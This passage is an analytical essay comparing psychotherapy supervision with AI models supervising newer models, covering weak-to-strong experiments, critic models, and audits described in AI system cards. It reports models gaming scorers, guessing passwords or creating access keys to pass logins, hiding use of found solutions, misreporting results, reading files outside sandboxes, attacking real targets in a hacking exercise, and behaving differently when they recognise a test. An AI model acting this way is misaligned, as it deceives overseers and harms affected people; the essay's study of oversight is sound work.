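On the multiple-choice questions, the student scored 79.4 before training, far above its teacher's 52.6. A student trained on correct labels scored 87.0. By the usual formula, the untrained student would already have recovered (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6), or 0.78, of the gap between the teacher and the student trained on correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measured improvement over the untrained student's score. On that stricter measure, unfiltered labels from the teacher gave about 87% of the improvement that correct labels gave, and filtered labels gave about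 101%.

The filter made little difference to these two students in multiple choice and maths. It helped more in chess, where the student even did better than one trained on correct labels, mostly because the filter had selected better puzzles to learn from. When the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, the student scored 43.6, almost the same as before. But in a different model family, OLMo, the largest student did worse on chess with filtered labels (41.5) than with correct ones (54.5).

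Uzunoğlu and colleagues also built a chain in which each trained student taught a larger model. The largest Qwen model scored 48.2 on chess puzzles at the end of this chain, compared with 44.1 when it learned directly from the smallest model and 39.1 at the end of a chain without the filter. This is encouraging for companies that use each model to help train the next, but training the filter required puzzles with known solutions, so the chain did not rely on the models' judgment alone.

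A filter may also be hard to build for the work that most needs oversight. The filter became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess, so one trained on maths might not work for conversations. It also favoured easier chess puzzles. Discarding the cases a supervisor can't judge leaves the student without guidance on them. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which strong models behaved as intended on prompts the weak supervisor understood but not on others.

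### Does this work for judging conversations?

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellows programme had AI agents work on the problem of weak supervision. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion, mainly on judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, found a method that recovered 0.97.

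The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so the 0.97 may be somewhat inflated. They also tried to game the scoring. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. The researchers disqualified entries like this.

The methods' results on other tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding. The second best recovered 0.75 in maths but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, performance improved by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They tried only that one idea, and they suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's own judgments well enough.

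There is therefore good evidence that a student can exceed its supervisor on tasks with checkable answers, where several teams have found this with different models. The evidence is mixed for judging conversations, and the one test on a production model found no clear gain. All of these experiments needed trusted labels to measure the gap between student and supervisor. They can't show what happens when nobody knows the right answer, which is when a company would most depend on a supervisor model.

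### Do a weaker model's critiques help?

A supervisor that can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution skips a step. In early work, models usually wrote critiques for people to read. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained critic models to find bugs in code written by models. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic reported fewer false bugs than the critic did alone.

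Jin and colleagues tested whether a weak model's critiques help a stronger model. The strong model answered a question, the weak one wrote a critique, and the strong one revised its answer. On instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, the strong model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On competition maths it rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of only two problems out of 60.

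A second attempt might have helped even without a critique, and the study did not test this by having the strong model simply revise its own work. There is some sign that a second attempt did help on the checkable instructions. The researchers also gave the model 16 attempts at each question and counted how often at least one was right. For the checkable instructions, this rate was 77.8% without critiques and 90.8% with them. It was still 88.0% when all 16 attempts received the same bad critique, where possible one that had already turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the science questions, however, bad critiques removed the benefit. The rate was 83.3% with them, compared with 83.8% without critiques and 90.4% with ordinary ones.

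Jin and colleagues don't report how often the critic objected to a correct answer. This false-alarm rate matters more as the successor improves. Let s be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that a critique fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The score changes by

f(1 − s) − h·s

Suppose critiques fix 30% of wrong answers. If the successor starts out right 72% of the time, critiques raise its overall accuracy as long as they spoil fewer than about 12% of its right answers. If it starts out right 95% of the time, the limit is about 1.6%. A critic that helped one generation could therefore lower the accuracy of the next, even if it fixed and spoiled answers at the same rates as before. The earlier experiments on notes suggest that a critic's false-alarm rate can also change quickly.

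Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to answer as if they had already read a helpful critique. On the checkable instructions, the score rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7% and was still close to that at the end of training. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training but fell back to 39.3% after ten. The researchers decided which critiques were helpful by checking whether the revised answers were correct, so the supervision here also relied partly on an answer key.

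Other teams have tried to train better critics. *RefCritic* (2025) rewarded a critic for judging solutions correctly and for improving another model's next attempt, mostly in mathematics. This worked better than training it only on example critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) compared two critics, one trained to write critiques that improved answers and one trained to write critiques that another model preferred. The second wrote fuller analyses, but its suggestions were often vague, and it sometimes criticised the wrong thing.

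*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that 96.2% of a sample of 600 critiques judged the answer correctly. But the researchers sampled only critiques that had helped turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the figure leaves out every false alarm. In the other 3.8%, the critic had apparently called a wrong answer right, and the model corrected it anyway. This is another sign that some of the benefit comes from having a second attempt.

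### Coaching with knowledge of what happened later

A supervisor that is no more capable than its student can still be useful if it knows something the student doesn't. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a teacher of this kind in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*. The student model had to assess research proposals, mainly in quantum research, using only what was known when they were written. The teacher could also see later evidence, such as results, reviews and citations.

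The student first scored a set of proposals, and another component picked out the cases it got most wrong. The teacher used the later evidence to work out why, then revised the student's scoring rubric, its rules for special cases or its stored notes. For example, if the student had given high marks for novelty because it believed a proposal's unsupported claims, the teacher could change the rubric to require more evidence. The researchers rejected revisions that revealed the outcome, and kept the rest only if they improved results on other proposals. The student's weights never changed, so people could read everything the teacher had taught it.

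To find out whether hindsight mattered, Fan and colleagues also ran the procedure with a teacher that saw only the original proposals:

| | No coaching | Coaching without hindsight | Coaching with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in scoring proposals | 0.292 | 0.242 | 0.233 |
| Share of pairs where the student chose the preferred proposal | 0.567 | 0.533 | 0.667 |

Most of the improvement in scoring came from coaching that didn't use hindsight. Coaching improved the choice between two proposals only when it used hindsight, but that result may be based on very few cases. All the reported shares are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test of 30 pairs. The difference between 0.533 and 0.667 would then be four pairs.

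A bigger problem is that language models with access to the later evidence produced the reference answers. The results therefore show that the student came to agree more with better-informed models, which doesn't establish that it got better at recognising good research. A stronger test would use outcomes that no model had judged, such as whether an experiment worked when another laboratory repeated it.

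## What AI companies report about earlier models assessing newer ones

The experiments so far were set up to study supervision. AI companies also use supervision to build and release products, and they describe some of this work in system cards, the long reports they publish alongside new models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Earlier Claude models did much of the assessment it describes, and the company discloses several things that went wrong.

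Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic later released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

System cards show what a company does with a real model, at a scale few academic researchers could match, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of supervision. Anthropic didn't train a second Mythos 5.1 with different graders, so we can't tell which of the model's habits came from its graders. The company also chooses what to publish. Other companies may use earlier models differently, so these findings shouldn't be taken as typical of the industry.

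### The jobs that earlier models do

In the September card, earlier models had these jobs:

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Investigator in the audit, setting up situations and playing the user | Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards |
| Judge in the audit | Mythos 5 |
| Looking for rewarded cheating during training | Opus 4.8 |
| Looking for reasoning about graders during training | Opus 4.8 |
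| Reviewing the draft assessment | Mythos 5 |

Anthropic also trained the new model partly on text that other models had generated, which is how student models picked up hidden preferences in some of the earlier experiments.

In the audit, an investigator puts the new model in a made-up situation and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The investigator can write the model's standing instructions, invent the results of software tools, or connect the model to a real but isolated computer. It can also rewind a conversation and try something else, so one session may include dozens of conversations. The judge scores the transcript on several dozen qualities, such as whether the model deceived the user or took drastic action nobody asked for.

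Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. In April, it had assessed Mythos Preview with 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios, according to a summary called *Automated Behavioral Audit*. The audit nearly doubled in size in five months. Staff read hundreds of transcripts, but the whole assessment produced tens of thousands, so models must have done most of the reading.

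The judge scores every transcript on every quality, even when the quality is irrelevant. A conversation about personal finance, for example, also gets a score for sexual content. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes some averages hard to interpret, and it could also hide a serious change. Suppose only 40 of the 4,100 sessions give the model a real opportunity to help with fraud, and its average score in those sessions rises from 2 to 6 out of 10. The overall average then rises by only

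(40 × 4) / 4,100 ≈ 0.04

points.

Anthropic mainly uses the scores to compare models, and a judge that is equally lenient toward all of them doesn't distort the comparison. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to accept users' unproven claims that they had permission for something harmful, but it ignored explicit restrictions less often.

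Mythos 5 was therefore both the judge and one of the models in the comparison. Favouring its own transcripts would have made its successor look worse, so self-preference can't explain why Mythos 5.1 came out ahead. A bigger concern is that if both models share a fault and Mythos 5 doesn't recognise it as one, neither model's score will reflect it.

According to Anthropic, these tests don't reuse prompts, tools or detailed scenarios from training, except where it says so. This makes the model less likely to have simply learned to pass the audit. But Anthropic also tests versions of the model throughout the later stages of training, so staff can adjust the training in response to the results.

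### Exploits that older models missed

Reinforcement learning trains models in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If an environment has a flaw, a model can get a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Fairly early in Mythos 5.1's training, staff noticed this in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. A small share of these tasks began at a login page but gave the model no password. Training rewarded the model for guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys to get past the login.

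Anthropic then tested its models on login pages in new environments without this flaw. All of them tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tampered with the system more seriously in about 20% of runs. In other new tasks, Mythos 5.1 had a reward hacking rate of about 15%. The company inspected all its computer-use environments and found that about half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. It removed these environments from future training runs, but too late to affect Mythos 5.1.

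Anthropic had checked the environments before using them, but with older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the exploits. It also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its methods. The rule that clinicians shouldn't supervise a treatment they couldn't provide applies here too, because the environments seemed safe only while the models checking them couldn't exploit them.

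This explanation works better for some exploits than others. Guessing a password takes little skill, and every production Claude model Anthropic tested did it. If the older models also guessed passwords during the checks, someone must have overlooked it or thought it harmless. Anthropic says its classifiers often can't determine what should count as a hack in such complex tasks. Part of the problem may therefore have been poor judgment about what the models did, which a more capable model wouldn't necessarily fix.

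Weaker models can still find more exploits if they try harder. Anthropic reports that they find more of the ones later models use when it gives them much more computing time, along with special prompts and tools. Repeated attempts should also help. If a model has probability q of finding an exploit in one attempt, its chance of finding it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

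If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit, the chance of finding it at least once is about 1% in 10 attempts and 63% in 1,000. A new model makes very many attempts in training, and training reinforces whatever works, so a check in which the older model makes only a few attempts per environment can easily miss exploits that training will find. But if the older model can't find an exploit at all, more attempts won't help.

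### Can an older judge count a newer model's cheating?

Opus 4.8 checked training episodes for cases where a model had earned a reward by getting answers or hidden tests from outside the task. In a large group of coding environments, it flagged about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. It flagged attempts to cheat much more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes in the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

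Using the same judge for every model makes the comparison fairer, but the judge may be better at spotting some models' cheating than others'. Leaving aside false alarms, the share of episodes it flags is

true rate of cheating × share of cheating the judge catches

A figure of 0.06% could mean that Mythos 5.1 cheated in 0.06% of episodes and Opus 4.8 caught every case, or that Mythos 5.1 cheated in 0.2% and Opus 4.8 caught three cases in ten. A more capable model might cheat in ways that an older judge doesn't recognise. This is only a possibility, but older models had already missed exploits in the computer-use environments.

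Another classifier compared the model's final report on its work with what the model had done, much as a researcher might compare a trainee's account of a session with a recording. In environments that the earliest models had also used, it found clear contradictions in 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes and 0.59% of Opus 4.6's.

Leaving something out was far more common than contradicting the record. In a separate test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose files already contained the solution, and the model used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. We can't compare the two percentages directly because the tasks were different, but in surveys of trainees, too, the rate of nondisclosure depended heavily on what the researchers counted. A supervisor model that checks only for false statements could miss many of its successor's omissions.

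### A slight bias towards Claude

Anthropic also tests whether its models grade more leniently when they think they are grading Claude. The model scores transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading a user, once after being told that Claude wrote them and once after being told that another leading model did. Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that Claude wrote them. Anthropic calls it the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias of this kind.

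The bias may be clear only in that it is unlikely to be due to chance. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, describes biases of under 0.2 points in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 as marginal.

An average of 0.1 points could come from many small errors or a few large ones. The average rises by 0.1 if the judge raises one score in ten by one point, or one score in 50 by five points. A few large errors would be much more worrying, because they could let a seriously bad transcript pass.

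This test isolates the effect of the name, because the transcript is the same both times. It can't detect favouritism that comes from familiar wording, because that would affect both scores equally. In the earlier studies of judges, familiar wording seemed to explain much of the family bias, and naming the writer didn't increase self-preference.

The bias didn't affect the audit of Mythos 5.1, because Mythos 5 was the judge, but it could become a problem if Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to judge later models.

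### Models that reason about being graded

Trainee therapists who expect an evaluation are careful about what they tell their supervisor. AI models sometimes write about their evaluation during training. Opus 4.8 checked Mythos 5.1's training transcripts for reasoning about a grader that the instructions hadn't mentioned. It found such reasoning in most of the long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. In environments that train the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

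The rates stayed fairly constant throughout reinforcement learning, so this stage probably didn't create the habit of reasoning about graders. Mythos 5.1 could have learned it earlier, perhaps from text about AI training or text written by other models. Testing this would require training another version without such text. Opus 5 reasoned about graders roughly as often as Mythos 5.1 on matched coding tasks, though Anthropic had chosen tasks from environments where such reasoning was common.

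Reasoning about a grader isn't necessarily bad. If a model writes that the grader will probably test its code with an empty file, and then makes the code handle empty files, the user benefits. Anthropic believes most of the flagged cases did not involve gaming the grader. It is more concerned about such reasoning in alignment training, where it could undermine oversight. A model that behaves well only for the grader would get the same scores as one that always behaves well.

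A model can also represent a situation as graded without saying so in its output. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's activations into short written descriptions. In one simulated conversation lasting many months, a user became heavily dependent on an early version of Mythos 5.1. The model responded well, for example by encouraging the user to talk to a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but one of the descriptions was "reward-model scoring example". These descriptions may be inaccurate. Anthropic also used the tool on transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, so the results don't show how common this is.

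The newer Mythos 5.2 seems more sensitive to being tested than Mythos 5.1. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge concluded from the model's activations that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that draws on the Mythos 5.2 system card. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the model behaves better or worse as a result, or by how much.

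An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a tempting shortcut. Some prompts began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding this line reduced how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if Fable 5.2 behaved this way in an audit that it recognised as a test, the audit would underestimate its cheating by a factor of about five.

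In the same tests, a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's other runs as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice initially thought the grader was wrong. After looking more closely, they found that the model had misreported the numbers used in its code and that the grader was right. Someone who relied on the model's account would have dismissed a correct warning, and supervisors have the same problem when they rely on trainees' self-reports.

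### The predecessor's review

Before publishing the September card, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to many of Anthropic's internal discussions. The company asked the model whether the draft misrepresented those discussions or left out important concerns. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists a similar review by Claude in its contents, so the company has done this more than once.

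Mythos 5's review called the draft accurate and "unusually candid" but noted some omissions. An outside partner had reported an incident in which the new model read files outside its test environment. Staff had grouped this with two similar observations, which the draft covered only in general terms. The draft also didn't mention a borderline audit result on sensitive content, and its list of the audit's blind spots left out some that staff knew about, such as the small number of scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviours.

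Anthropic published the review with a reply. In it, Anthropic said it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two observations, which it considered less concerning than the reported incident. It also said that the borderline result was within the noise and that no feasible number of sessions could measure rare behaviours well.

That last point is partly right. If a behaviour occurs in one session in 10,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions has about a 66% chance of never seeing it:

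(1 − 0.0001)^4,100 ≈ 0.66

Anthropic's reply doesn't fully answer the review's complaint, which was that there were too few relevant scenarios. Anthropic can write scenarios that make a rare behaviour more likely, and it already does this for other behaviours in the audit.

It is good that Anthropic published these reservations, since outsiders might not have learned of the omissions otherwise. But the review is a weak independent check. Mythos 5 had been both an investigator and the judge in the audit, so it was reviewing an assessment that relied heavily on its own judgments. If it missed a fault as the judge, it would probably miss it again as the reviewer. Comparing the draft with internal discussions also can't reveal problems that staff had missed.

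### What the audit missed and outsiders found

Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in the audit:

- Simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would.
- Flaws in the simulated computers can reveal that the situation is a test.
- The audit covers few very long tasks.
- One investigator plays all the other AI agents, which may be unrealistic.
- Most sessions are in English.
- The audit doesn't look for subtle misbehaviour after a user has got around the model's safeguards.
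- It needs more impossible tasks, because models sometimes try to break out of their test environment when they can't succeed any other way.

These gaps all concern the situations the audit covers. A systematic error by the judge, Mythos 5, could affect scores in every kind of scenario, but none of the gaps concerns the judge. Anthropic has since worked on some of them. Three weeks later, its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that testing now covered longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

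Those incidents are the clearest evidence that the audit misses things. In the September card, Anthropic says that outside evaluators caught the recent cases, which its internal evaluations did not catch. In one case, the partner mentioned above had let Fable 5.1 send code to a compiler outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it shouldn't have had access to. The partner then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, which nobody had noticed at the time. Anthropic rated the incident low severity because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test.

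The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a much more serious problem with Mythos 5 after giving it a simulated hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

The institute's researchers later recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies.

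The institute first reported the incident on 4 August, four weeks before the card came out. So Anthropic relied on Mythos 5 to judge its successor even though the public already knew that Mythos 5 sometimes badly overstepped its limits. It could still be a good judge, since doing a job and judging it are different skills. Its answers to direct questions suggest that it can recognise harm that it would itself cause. But if it accepts weak excuses for its own actions, it might also accept them in a successor's transcript.

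Anthropic found some other incidents itself, but only by searching old transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises that were accidentally connected to the internet. AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts and led the company to three of them. The search missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth case, which staff discovered while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

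Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and judged only the same four incidents to be serious.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the search. If Claude caught 80% of such incidents, and each catch was independent, it would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The four also came from exercises that the same partner had built, so they may be a poor guide to how well Claude would spot a different kind of incident.

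Outside evaluators aren't always fully independent either. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) tested how well it could do AI research, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The published version doesn't show what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

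## Design measures tried in clinics and with models

Guidelines for psychotherapists contain plenty of advice on supervising well, but researchers have tested little of it. Tugendrajch, Sheerin and colleagues (2021), in *What is the evidence for supervision best practices?*, compared guidelines for psychologists, counsellors and social workers and found 17 shared elements. They found only 26 studies, with 28 separate samples, that related any of these elements to results for therapists, supervisors or clients. Another review, *Empirical research in clinical supervision*, used wide criteria but found only 15 empirical studies.

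A measure's popularity among clinicians is a weak reason for AI developers to adopt it. Five common measures have fairly clear counterparts in AI, but the evidence for them is uneven.

### Inspecting the work itself

With recordings or live observation, supervisors don't have to rely on what trainees report. Beckman, Lindqvist and colleagues (2022), in *Correspondence between practitioners’ self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings*, studied 134 staff of a Swedish agency that treats young people with psychosocial problems and adults with addictions. The staff recorded conversations over 12 months and rated their own skills after each one. Their ratings were only weakly related to those of trained observers.

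Half the staff also had monthly supervision based on the observers' scores, but they became no better at judging themselves than the staff in ordinary group supervision. However, nobody showed them how their own ratings compared with the observers', which would be the obvious way to teach accurate self-rating. The study also lost about 40% of its participants.

Self-reports can be more accurate than this when they concern specific techniques. Marino, Porter and colleagues (2026), in *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy*, compared the reports of 18 New York therapists with observers' ratings of 165 sessions recorded between 2007 and 2012. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.76 for the overall use of family therapy techniques, but only 0.31 for whether the therapist had explored "core relational family themes",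 a much vaguer item. Therapists also overestimated their use of the techniques in sessions with only one person.

It is less clear that seeing more of the work makes supervision more effective. In live supervision, the supervisor watches the session and gives advice during it, for example through an earpiece or on a screen. Maaß, Kühne and colleagues (2022), in *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training*, found 138 publications on it. While 87% were favorable, only eight were randomized trials, with 339 participants in total. Live supervision did better than no supervision in 78% of the trials' comparisons, but better than supervision after the session in only 13%. Small trials often miss real differences, so live supervision could still have a modest advantage over supervision after the session.

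In a later experiment by Maaß, Kühne and Ay-Bryson, 69 psychology students each held two simulated therapy sessions, and half of them had live supervision in the second. Observers rated the supervised students' skills at least 0.91 standard deviations higher, a large effect. But these students were receiving advice during the rated session, so the experiment shows only that they could use it. A third session without a supervisor would have shown whether they had learned anything.

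The best trial of recordings is *A randomized controlled effectiveness trial of training strategies in cognitive processing therapy* (Monson, Shields and colleagues, 2018), which randomly assigned 134 therapists who were learning a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder to three groups. After the initial workshop, one group had no expert consultation, another discussed their cases with an expert, and a third discussed their cases and also listened to parts of their recorded sessions. Clients' symptom scores fell by 19.64 points when therapists only discussed cases and by 10.54 points when they had no consultation. Surprisingly, consultation with recordings had almost no advantage over no consultation, as Schreyer and colleagues report in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*.

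Monson and colleagues suggested that listening to recordings had used up time for discussion. If a supervisor has 12 minutes for a case, playing five minutes of tape leaves seven for discussion. The treatment was also highly structured, so the consultants may have had a good idea of what happened in a session without hearing it. The difference between case discussion and no consultation was only just significant (p = 0.043), so this trial alone isn't a good reason to avoid recordings.

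An older study, *Clinical supervision of the initial interview*, supports direct observation. It compared the charts of 78 patients whose first interview a supervisor had observed with those of 78 patients whose therapists had traditional supervision. More than twice as many of the observed patients were still in treatment or had successfully completed a short treatment. Picking the charts at random did not make the two groups comparable. The observed patients had less severe diagnoses, so they may have been healthier to begin with.

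Trainee psychiatrists in *Videotape recording of dynamic psychotherapy* found it stressful to tape a session for their supervisors, and they were less keen on taping afterwards.

Neither drawback matters much for models. Reading whole transcripts also reveals what a summary would leave out, such as Mythos 5.1's use of solutions it had found in its files. This measure therefore transfers well for finding out what the successor did.

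However, the supervisor model may judge worse after reading the successor's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a model answer multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a remark that most people had chosen option B. A second model, the auditor, read the question and the first model's full reasoning and answer, then gave a final answer. Across five auditors and four kinds of cue, reading the reasoning made the auditor more accurate than when it answered the same questions alone in ten of the 20 combinations, and less accurate in the other ten.

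As a precaution, a developer could have the supervisor model judge the successor's answer before reading its reasoning, then judge it again afterwards. If the second judgment is often less accurate on questions with known answers, the developer knows that the successor's reasoning is misleading the supervisor.

### Tying judgments to outcomes

Clinics can check supervision against clients' own reports. Showing these reports to trainees and supervisors seemed to help in the trial by Reese and colleagues. Measuring therapists' skill is a poor substitute. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes a German trial in which independent raters gave scores and brief suggestions to some trainees treating depression. These trainees became more competent than those without this feedback, but neither their clients' depression nor their alliance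 with clients improved more.

AI developers have a much better outcome measure wherever they can check an answer, but they may look only at the average. In Yue and Vance's experiment, 2.3% of the training questions were about the capitals of former states. If a test had the same mix, a model that could no longer answer any of these questions correctly would score at most 2.3 percentage points lower overall, and a small improvement elsewhere could cancel out the drop.

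The average was also misleading in Wang and colleagues' study. Adding GPT-4o as an auditor raised accuracy on their test questions from 80.5% to 82.4%, but all of the gain came from questions with a false expert recommendation, where accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. On questions with the other three kinds of cue, accuracy was slightly lower with the auditor than without it.

When results are broken down by category, some categories will look bad by chance, so developers can test those categories again on new questions. With that precaution, category breakdowns should work better for AI than they do in clinics, at least where developers can check the answers.

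### Calibrating the grader

Training people to rate therapy consistently takes a lot of work. Beckman and colleagues' observers had 120 hours of training, then met every week to rate recordings together. Twice a year, they double-rated 12 randomly chosen recordings. Marino and colleagues' observers trained twice a week for two months, then met weekly to prevent drift, a gradual change in how raters apply a scale.

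Even then, agreement depended on what the observers judged. In the Swedish study, agreement was 0.98 for the number of open questions the therapist asked, 0.69 for empathy and 0.44 for how well the therapist drew out the client's own reasons to change. A supervisor model would probably also be more consistent if it counted the unsupported claims in an answer instead of rating the answer's honesty.

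Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools* warns that raters who train together can agree closely with each other while scoring at a different level from another group. A trainee could then pass at one clinic and fail at another, even though the raters within each clinic agreed. Likewise, developers would be wrong to treat a judge model's consistency over five runs as a sign that its judgments are right.

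Ordinary clinics can rarely afford this much training. *Measurement Training and Feedback System for Implementation of family-based services* describes a planned trial of a cheaper approach, in which online training adapted from that given to observers teaches therapists to rate their own sessions. The paper can't yet show whether the approach works.

For a supervisor model, calibration means having it grade answers that people have already labelled. This shows how often it catches a fault and how often it raises a false alarm, and a developer can use both numbers to correct an audit. If the model catches a share c of faulty answers and wrongly flags a share f of sound ones, and it flags a share r of all answers, the true share of faulty answers is

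(r − f) / (c − f)

If a grader catches 80% of faults, wrongly flags 5% of sound answers and flags 11% of the successor's answers overall, the successor's true fault rate is (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 8%. This correction works even if the grader isn't especially good, as long as the developer knows its error rates.

The correction fails if the successor's faults are harder to spot than those in the labelled set. If the grader catches only 40% of the successor's faults, the same 11% means that about 17% of the answers are faulty. Human raters' grading drifts while the work stays much the same, but with models the work is more likely to change than the grading. A supervisor model with fixed weights and instructions, and no notes from earlier sessions, will keep grading the same way while each successor makes new kinds of mistakes. Developers should therefore label a fresh sample of answers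 from every successor.

They also need enough labels. If a grader misses five of 25 known faults, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 39%. If it misses 80 of 400, the range is 16% to 24%. Small sets can still be enough to choose between graders that differ a lot.

Calibration transfers well to models, and it should be quicker than in clinics because a model needs no time to practise. The weak part is the human judgments used as labels. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two people comparing ordinary chatbot answers agreed only about two thirds of the time, so a grader can't be calibrated very precisely against such judgments. Planting known errors in good answers partly avoids this problem, though planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

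### Bringing in a supervisor with different errors

Therapists often take difficult cases to an outside colleague, who may notice what the usual supervisor has missed. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment*, an expert, a peer, the therapists and the parents rated how faithfully therapists had delivered a treatment. The peer's ratings of individual items came closest to the expert's, perhaps because people find it hard to be objective about a treatment they are giving or receiving. But the peer and the expert could also have agreed because they shared misconceptions. Monson and colleagues showed that consultation can help clients, but they compared it with no consultation, so we can't tell from their trial whether an outsider is better than the usual supervisor.

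With models, researchers can measure whether two supervisors make the same errors. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, did this for 18 models from six families. Two models will often both fail a hard question, which says little about whether they are independent. The researchers therefore estimated how often each model fails questions of a given difficulty, and looked for shared failures beyond what that would predict. Their main measure is the average over all questions of

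a · (F − p₁p₂)

Here F is 1 if both models fail the question and 0 otherwise, and p₁ and p₂ are their chances of failing a question of that difficulty. The weight, a, is the share of the other models that answered correctly, so a shared failure on an easy question counts for more.

For example, if two models each fail 10% of a set of questions that 90% of the other models answer correctly, and their failures are independent, they would both fail the same 1% of the questions. If they both fail the same 5% instead, the excess is four percentage points, or 3.6 after weighting. A second measure is whether the models pick the same wrong option more often than that option's general popularity would explain.

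Models from the same family often failed together, especially the Llama models. But Kuai and colleagues also found links between leading models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second judge from another company may therefore not be independent of the first.

They also report that judges tended to approve more wrong answers from models whose errors resembled their own, with correlations of about 0.5 on law and business questions and 0.45 in mathematics. Part of this may reflect how accurate the graded models were. If a judge approves every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, about 2% of the answers it approves will be wrong for a model that is right 90% of the time, and about 12% for a model that is right 60% of the time. The judge would seem more lenient towards the weaker model even though it treats both the same, and the weaker model also makes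 more errors that could resemble the judge's own.

Adjusting for errors the judges shared made little practical difference in this study. A majority vote of three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Giving the more accurate judges more weight raised this to 88.1%, and adding the adjustment for shared errors raised it to 88.2%. With only three judges there was little to adjust, so the method might help more with a larger panel.

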